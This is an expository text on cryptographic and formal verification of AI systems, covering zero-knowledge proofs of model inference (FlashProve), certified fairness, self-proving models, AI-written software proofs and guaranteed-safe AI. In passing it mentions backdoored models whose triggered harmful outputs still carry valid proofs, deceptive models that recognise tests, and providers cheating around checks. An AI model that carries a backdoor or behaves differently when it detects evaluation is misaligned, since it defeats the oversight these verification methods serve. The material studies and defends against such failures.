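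The checker treats the error terms as the coefficients of one polynomial E, which is zero everywhere if every term is zero and at fewer than a trillion points otherwise. It picks a random point r out of about 2¹²⁸ and asks the prover for E(r), which should be zero. A false computation passes with probability at most 10¹² / 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Further random checks on the encoded record confirm that the prover's answer matches the record it committed to.

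The prover must commit before it learns r, since otherwise it could choose wrong numbers whose errors cancel at that point. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes the need for a live checker: the prover hashes its own commitment and uses the result as r. Anyone can recompute this hash, and any change to the record produces a new r.

A dishonest prover can still try many slightly different records in private until it gets a favourable r. Designers therefore choose the parameters so that success would take an infeasible number of attempts, often about 2¹²⁸. At a billion trillion attempts per second, that would take about 11 billion years. Accepted proofs of false statements exist, but nobody can find one. Some safe networks are expected to have no short certificate, but that expectation concerns checkers that never accept a false statement, so SNARKs don't conflict with it.

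### FlashProve

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. A routing service could substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model's weights and then prove that an output came from them. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the output came from them. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

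The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. After each request, the provider repeats the calculation, records the matrix products, roundings and nonlinear functions, and proves that every step is correct for the committed weights.

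Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. 孙 (2026) explains that each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 alternative blocks, of which the model picks one, plus a block that it always uses, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report. About 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active per token, and FlashProve's work grows with the active parameters rather than the total. The proof confirms that the model picked the right block without revealing which one.

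| Quantity | Size or time |
|---|---|
| Weights, at 4 bits per parameter | about 200 GB |
| Commitment and related files, downloaded once | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for one request of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB |
| Proving one request alone | 58 s on one H100 graphics processor |
| Proving 24 requests together | 223 s on one H100 |
| Checking one proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one |

*FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, from 孙 and Pogorelec. The size of the weights follows from the parameter count.*

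The weights take up more than 10,000 times as much space as the proof. Running the model on 1,024 tokens takes about 35 trillion additions and multiplications. At 100 billion operations per second, a single processor thread would need almost six minutes to do this, with the weights in memory. Checking the proof takes that thread 21 seconds and does not require the weights.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove a run of the same model on 1,000 tokens. Its proof was 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check. The hardware and the exact tasks differed, so the times don't give a precise speed-up, but FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller. Proofs can also have a constant size, however long the computation. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can produce a second proof that the check succeeded. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference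 of Models* (2025) composes proofs in this way for a version of the DeepSeek model.

The provider does most of the computation. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison is with vLLM's prefill, the stage in which a model processes a given text in one pass. Generating text one token at a time usually takes longer per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

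### What a proof of an output covers

In the main test, each proof confirmed only that the first token after the prompt was the one the committed model scored highest. The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request. When the proofs covered every reply token, proving took no measurably longer, and the speed was about 39 reply tokens per second.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists further restrictions. FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, whereas most services choose tokens partly at random. Requests are limited to 1,024 tokens, and the proof applies to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers.

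The last restriction matters because providers serve models in floating point. Suppose the whole-number version scores one token at 7.001 and another at 7.000, and rounding on the provider's hardware reverses their order. An honest provider could not then produce a proof for the reply it sent. Song (2026) raises this objection in *FlashProve-Next* and adds that a missing proof can leak information, because whether the two versions disagree depends on the hidden weights and calculations.

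Song's alternative commits to the floating-point model as deployed. It checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation and allows each a small rounding error. If at least half of a calculation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the probability that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts at cheating succeeds is only about 2⁻⁴¹. But the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that gets slightly less than half of the calculation wrong. Lowering this threshold to 10% requires 691 samples and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also estimates that a provider could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt by designing a cheat around the checks, and excludes such cheats from the guarantee. Song's complete measurements cover only models with up to a few billion parameters, far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick.

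Trusted hardware requires less computation than a cryptographic proof. A chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 chips offer.

FlashProve's commitment identifies a set of weights but gives no information about their quality. If a provider commits to a cheap model from the start, all its proofs will still be valid. If the model contains a backdoor, even the proof for the harmful output that the trigger produces will be valid. Each proof covers the output for one prompt and gives no information about the outputs for other prompts.

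The proofs are still useful alongside other evidence about the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that an auditor could use them to confirm that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated, not a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Anthropic also imagines a provider proving that a model spent a million tokens looking for a flaw in a piece of software and found none. At 39 reply tokens per second, one H100 would need about seven hours for this. Such a proof would confirm that the search took place, but not that the model could find a flaw or tried to.

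A customer may also read a reply before its proof exists, because FlashProve generates the proof afterwards on separate hardware. Checking the proof can therefore reveal tampering, but it can't undo the effects of a malicious reply or retrieve leaked information.

### Which parts Lean has verified

Claude helped to build FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete (an honest prover can always convince the checker), sound and zero-knowledge.

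FlashProve has two checkers. One is written in Lean and is proved to accept only statements covered by the soundness theorem, but it is slow. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but no theorem shows that they always will. The prover is not formally verified. Errors in it can't make a correct checker accept a false statement, but they could cause a proof to fail or to leak information about the weights. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the written protocol, the Lean version and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand.

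### Proving that an analysis of a network succeeded

FlashProve proves the result of running a model on an input. The same cryptography can prove the result of running a verifier on a model:

"I know weights θ that match the published commitment c, and the analysis program A, given θ, returns 'the property holds'."

If A is sound, the committed network has the property for every input in the specification. The customer never sees the weights. If the provider also proves that each output came from the weights committed to in c, the customer knows that the model that produced the outputs has the property.

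A bank could use this to show that its secret lending model treats people fairly. One common standard, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar decisions. For example, changing only an applicant's sex should not change the outcome. In *Azkaban*, Baluta and colleagues (2026) certify individual fairness and local robustness by running interval analysis inside a zero-knowledge proof. Their system handles feed-forward networks and convolutional networks, a common design for images.

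They found that earlier protocols of this kind could certify false claims because of rounding. The cryptography works with whole numbers, so a program must store fractions as whole numbers of small units, which usually loses more precision than floating point does. Suppose a program keeps two decimal places and rounds to the nearest value after every multiplication. A neuron adds 100 products, each equal to 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144. The program rounds each product to 0.01 and gets a total of 1.00, although the true total is 1.44. If it treats 1.00 as an upper bound, it will accept the false claim that the total never exceeds 1.2, and the cryptographic proof will correctly show that the program accepted it.

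Rounding every product up to 0.02 gives 2.00, a valid but loose bound. Keeping four decimal places during the addition and rounding up once at the end gives 1.44. Azkaban has its own rules for sums of products and for division that keep every interval valid without making the proof take too much computation. Nonlinear functions also need care. The interval rule for ReLU depends on whether a neuron's input can be positive, negative or both, and a proof that looked different in each case could reveal something about the weights.

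Baluta and colleagues report that Azkaban cuts total proof time for individual fairness by up to two orders of magnitude over the best earlier protocol and works on much larger models. They also believe it is the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge. Because Azkaban relies on interval analysis, it can certify a robust network only if the interval bounds are tight, for instance because of certified training.

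*Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that proves that programs written in standard programming languages were executed correctly. In principle, a developer could use such a system on the checker for Marabou's certificates and send the customer a proof that the developer has a certificate the checker accepts. An average minimised certificate for an ACAS Xu network would take up as much as 257 megabytes at eight bytes per number, and the proof could be much smaller.

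The developer must have the full certificate before producing a short proof. The "knowledge" in a SNARK's name means that anyone who can produce valid proofs must, except with negligible probability, hold the data that the statement is about. The developer has no certificate to shorten for the ACAS Xu properties on which Marabou ran out of time.

The same is true of an exhaustive check. Running the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers on all its inputs takes about 140 trillion operations. At the rate FlashProve achieved on Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 would need about 40 seconds to prove the result, although so small a model would probably run less efficiently. The client would then have a short proof of the model's exact accuracy, but no explanation of how the model works. For the version that reads 20 numbers, the exhaustive check is too long to run or to prove. But a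 developer could turn Gross and colleagues' cubic proof for that version, which avoids the exhaustive check, into a short cryptographic proof.

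## Proofs of a model's outputs and of the software around it

A proof of inference confirms which network produced an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, without any proof about the network. For example, if a model outputs an assignment that is supposed to satisfy a logic formula, a few lines of code can substitute the values and evaluate the formula.

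This approach replaces one certificate for the whole network with a small certificate for each output. The checker never reads the weights, so the network's size, its training and any backdoor make no difference to the check. But the user has to run the checker on every answer and needs a precise definition of a right answer. If a check fails, the user has no confirmed answer.

A checker can also test each action a network proposes before it is carried out. Suppose a very large network steers the vehicle in the barrier-function example, which must stay within 1 metre of its lane's centre while gusts push it by up to 0.4 metres per step. The network reads the position x and proposes a sideways movement u. With a gust w, the next position would be x + u + w, so the checker permits the movement only if x + u lies between −0.6 and 0.6. At x = 0.8, it permits movements between −1.4 and −0.2 metres.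 If the checker rejects a proposal, it uses u = −x instead, which leaves the vehicle at most 0.4 metres from the centre.

With this checker, the vehicle never leaves its permitted band, and the proof takes a few lines that don't mention the network. The ride may still be unpleasant, because the network can make the vehicle weave within the band.

### Self-proving models

Most model answers come without evidence that a checker could use. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) proposes training models to supply it. A self-proving model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed verifier that this particular answer is correct. The verifier is a small program that checks answers and does not analyse the model's weights. It may send the model queries, some chosen at random, before it accepts or rejects.

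The definition has two parts:

- **Soundness.** For every input x and every prover, however dishonest, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.
- **Verifiability.** When x comes from a stated distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that soundness has to hold against every prover, while verifiability is an average over inputs. Soundness depends only on the verifier, so people can prove it once and the proof still holds however the model changes. Verifiability depends on the model, and testers estimate its level, β, by sampling. If their estimate is too high, users get fewer confirmed answers than they expected, but the limit on wrong answers that get confirmed stays the same.

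Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18. The model also has to output two whole numbers that combine the inputs into the answer, here 4 and −5:

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

The verifier first checks that 18 divides both inputs. It then checks the equation, which implies that 18 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left side and hence 18. The verifier would reject an answer of 9. Although 9 divides both inputs, every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18, so none equals 9. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0.

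The team trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. A model with ordinary training gave the right answer for almost all pairs but could not prove that its answers were correct. The team then compared three ways of teaching it to do so.

Transcript learning trains the model to imitate, one token at a time, exchanges that the verifier accepted. It requires a supply of these exchanges, which Euclid's algorithm easily produces for common divisors. The verifier accepted 60.3% of the resulting model's answers.

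Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback needs no example proofs. The model writes its own, the verifier accepts or rejects them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. But the model has to succeed occasionally from the start, because if only one attempt in a million passed, it would need about a million attempts for each useful signal. Amit and colleagues therefore started with the model from transcript learning, and the share of accepted answers rose to 78.3%.

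The third method adds the intermediate steps to the examples. For 252 and 198, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

252 = 1 × 198 + 54

198 = 3 × 54 + 36

54 = 1 × 36 + 18

Working backwards from the last line gives the numbers 4 and −5. A model that writes out such steps doesn't have to produce the two numbers in a single step. The verifier accepted 96.0% of this model's answers.

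All three models gave the right divisor about 99% of the time, so after plain transcript learning nearly 40% of the answers were correct but unproved. One wrong digit in either number invalidates a proof. The experiment demonstrates the training methods on a problem that an ordinary program solves instantly. For harder problems, the main difficulty may be getting enough example proofs.

A checker who can question a prover can also verify more than one who only reads a written certificate. In 1990, complexity theorists proved that a prover can convince a fast checker that a logic formula has no solution, even though such formulas may have no short certificate. The checker asks random questions and has only a tiny probability of accepting a false claim, however powerful the prover is. The claim that a network has a property can be translated into a claim that a formula has no solution, so a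 short exchange could in principle confirm it. But the prover needs exponential time in the known methods, so they don't help with networks that are already too hard to verify.

Self-proving models need a task for which a program can recognise correct answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this work and related proposals rely on hand-written verifiers, and trains the verifier too. A trained verifier can judge answers on tasks where nobody has formally defined correctness, but it is also a network and may accept a wrong answer. A human verifier can make the same mistake. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, most work on verifying outputs either uses verification only for training or assumes that the verifier checks correctly.

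### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

When a model's output is a program, one proof can cover every later run of that program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote that he would choose AI-generated code with a proof over handwritten code. He added that a language model does no harm by inventing nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Until recently, most software went without proofs because they took too much work to write. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its size at 8,700 lines of C and its proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof per line of program. The work took 20 person-years. For CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one.

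AI models now write far longer proofs in days. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing that many lines would have taken 1,300 person-years, though AI-written proofs may well be wordier than human ones.

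In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the proofs about transformers that find the largest number. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the generated input to the library.

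According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 fuzz tests into proofs that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable share of them. An attempt to prove that a program never crashes must fail if any input crashes it, and while working on the proofs Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

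The proofs hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, not for whatever machine a user has. They also don't establish that a library works correctly, since a program that decompresses every photograph into a blank image can still satisfy a no-crash property.

Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of a single system in November 2026. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a team of AI agents that they applied to libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messenger. A person guides one agent in writing the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms it against the approved specification. Four of the proved properties are:

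- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider can't learn the secret key that two users agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** a message that appears to come from a certain user really does.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the users' devices have exchanged fresh keys.

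Earlier proofs of such guarantees usually concerned an abstract description of a protocol, so a programming error could undermine the guarantees. Chaudhuri and colleagues connected the guarantees to the unmodified code as it runs on an AArch64 processor, the type found in most phones, and call their proofs the first to do so for a widely used cryptographic protocol. They analysed a test harness that calls parts of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the harness covers sessions and messages between two people, not the whole library.

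| Proof | Length in lines | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (people) | 200,000 | 23 per line of program |
| CompCert compiler (people) | not stated | 8 per line of program |
| Signal harness (AI) | 6.5 million | 250 per line of trusted specification |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (AI) | 13 million | 100,000 per page of Wiles's proof |
| No-crash properties (AI) | 180 million to 1 billion | 0.75 to 4.2 million per entry point |

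*Lengths of machine-checked proofs. The ratios for AI-written proofs follow from the total lengths.*

The lengths of the AI-written proofs are approximate. For Signal, the figure of 6.5 million comes from the technical report, but *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million. For the no-crash proofs, one count is about 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem includes a lot of earlier mathematics that Wiles could simply cite.

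### Why long proofs have become tolerable

People had to write the seL4 proof, so every extra line took more labour. When one machine writes a proof and another checks it, nobody needs to read the proof. For Signal, people have to examine the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model on which the proof rests, which make up less than half a percent of the total. The 6.5 million lines of proof require only computing time and storage.

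The length of the no-crash proofs written by AI systems weakens one objection to large certificates for neural networks. At 40 characters per line, these proofs would take up 7 to 40 gigabytes, as much as the weights of a model with 4 to 20 billion 16-bit parameters. AI systems therefore already write proofs about as long as a certificate with one number per parameter would be for a fairly large network.

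But all these proofs are about programs and theorems. When a programmer checks the length of a message before copying it into memory, the code contains a reason why the copy is safe, which a proof can use. Training leaves no such record in a network's weights, so an AI prover has the same two options as any other prover. It can split the problem into cases, whose number may grow exponentially, or look for a structure that nobody has yet found.

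Proofs of software are still useful when a system contains an unverified network, because a proof about all inputs covers those the network produces. If a language model's output goes to a decompression library, a proof that the library never crashes holds for every file the model could produce, including one designed as an attack. Similarly, if a program decides which files an AI agent may open, a proof that covers every request holds even when the agent's requests are malicious. The division of labour is the same as in proof-carrying code, with the model as the untrusted party.

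### The specification problem

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated property, but people still have to decide whether that property is the one they wanted. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules out this program. But a program that sorts correctly and also sends the list to a stranger still passes, so the specification must also limit side effects.

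*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to translate a software toolkit into Lean and reason about it. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find errors, but say it doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct. A proof about the translation applies only to the translation, and a mistake in the translation can hide a mistake in the code. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification and the model of the system.

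Anthropic and DeepMind worked with compiled code, so the proofs need neither a mathematical account of the programming language nor a correct compiler. Keles considers this an improvement but thinks that the part people have to trust is still huge, since it includes the processor model and, for the no-crash proofs, the model of Linux. The software that a verified program runs on may also fail. For example, *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that any Lean program needs to run.

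Keles also worries that nobody can review all the software now called "formally verified" as carefully as researchers reviewed seL4 and CompCert. Bugs turned up in those systems even after other researchers had reviewed them at length and built further systems on them. He roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software with this label by perhaps a thousand. He would drop the label and have people state which properties of which system they have proved, and on what assumptions.

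A system that acts in the world needs a broader specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs to verification: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. For a neural network, S is the easy part because the weights define the function exactly. E may include other drivers, the weather or the people who read a chatbot's answers. Φ may involve concepts such as "pedestrian" that have no mathematical definition, which is usually why developers chose to train a network.

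Local robustness avoids both difficulties. It needs no definition of a pedestrian, because it concerns only whether the network gives similar images the same label. However, a network can be locally robust around an image that it labels wrongly or that no camera will ever produce.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed to face the specification problem directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

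1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The group distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Some events have known probabilities, like the fall of a die. For others nobody can name a probability, and a cautious model has to allow a whole set W of possible worlds. One way to write the statement to be proved is

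P(unacceptable effect in world w) ≤ δ for every w in W,

where δ is the risk that people are willing to accept. In the vehicle example, W contains every sequence of gusts up to 0.4 metres, the unacceptable effect is a distance of more than 1 metre from the centre, and δ is zero. The checker that replaces dangerous movements is a verifier that works while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues count such checks as part of their approach, along with proofs that developers complete before deployment.

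Supporters argue that testing can fail because an adversary may find dangerous inputs that the testers missed, or because a deceptive model may recognise the tests. A proof that covers all permitted inputs removes both weaknesses within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that parties who distrust each other, such as rival companies or states, could agree on a specification and then check the certificate themselves.

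Tegmark and Omohundro made a more sweeping case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They see it as the most powerful tool for controlling AI, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They extend proof-carrying code to hardware, so that chips would run only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. Someone who wanted to spread a virus would then face an obstacle at every step, because the AI that designs molecules, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof.

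Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that builds the world model and the proofs needed to decide whether another AI's proposed actions are safe. Power grid operators, for example, could let a powerful model suggest how to balance supply and demand but carry out only plans that come with a proof.

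### Objections and replies

Critics object that proofs apply to mathematical symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers have proved many properties of the software in spacecraft and self-driving cars, but no one has proved that a car won't crash. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal tools to check the design of part of its landing electronics, but that check could not rule out a defective transistor or an unexpected gust. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

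For many of the dangers that people fear most, an exact world model is far out of reach. Whether a new DNA sequence could harm people depends on what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complex. Predictions also need data about the body's starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about a million times as much and would show its structure at only one moment.

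Harm is hard to define. A genuine photograph with no caption can mislead people if someone posts it during an unrelated election, but inform them in an encyclopedia. No property of the image separates the two cases, so a specification of harm would have to describe what readers already believe and what they will do next, which the model's developers can't know.

The best reply is that a useful proof need not settle such questions. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and chips that stop working outside a permitted area. A proof about the synthesiser's software requires a list and a rule for comparing sequences with it, not a simulation of a human body. The work on Signal suggests that such proofs are now practical. But the guarantee is narrower, since a dangerous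 sequence missing from the list would pass.

A world model can also be cautious instead of exact. In the vehicle example, the proof needs only an upper limit on the gusts, not a prediction of each one. But an overly cautious model, like a loose relaxation in a neural network verifier, can make it impossible to prove that safe actions are safe. If the model allowed gusts of more than 1 metre, the checker would find no safe movement from any position, so the vehicle could not drive. A synthesiser that made only sequences known to be harmless would likewise block much legitimate research. A practical model must be wide enough to contain the real world and still narrow enough to permit useful actions. This seems plausible for lanes and power grids, but nobody has proposed a model that comes close for conversations with millions of people.

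Another objection is that the machine a customer uses may not be the one the proof describes. Somebody could tamper with the synthesiser after its inspection, or a company could serve a different model from the one in the certificate. Proofs of inference now address the second problem by tying an output to committed weights. Physical devices still need seals, sensors and inspections, and a proof about them depends on these working.

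Critics also doubted that AI would help in time. They mostly granted that it would improve at finding proofs, but doubted that it would soon be able to write accurate world models and specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that automated theorem proving was close to a breakthrough, and within three years they were right. There is less evidence that AI can write accurate world models and specifications. AlphaProof Code includes an agent that drafts specifications, but a person guides it, and it could build on exact definitions of secrecy and authentication that cryptographers had spent decades working out, whereas no comparable definition of a harmless conversation exists.

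*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends more research on quantitative guarantees, which it compares with the risk limits for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It lists AI-written code, the software that connects models to tools, and containment measures as candidates for formal verification. It concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models themselves.
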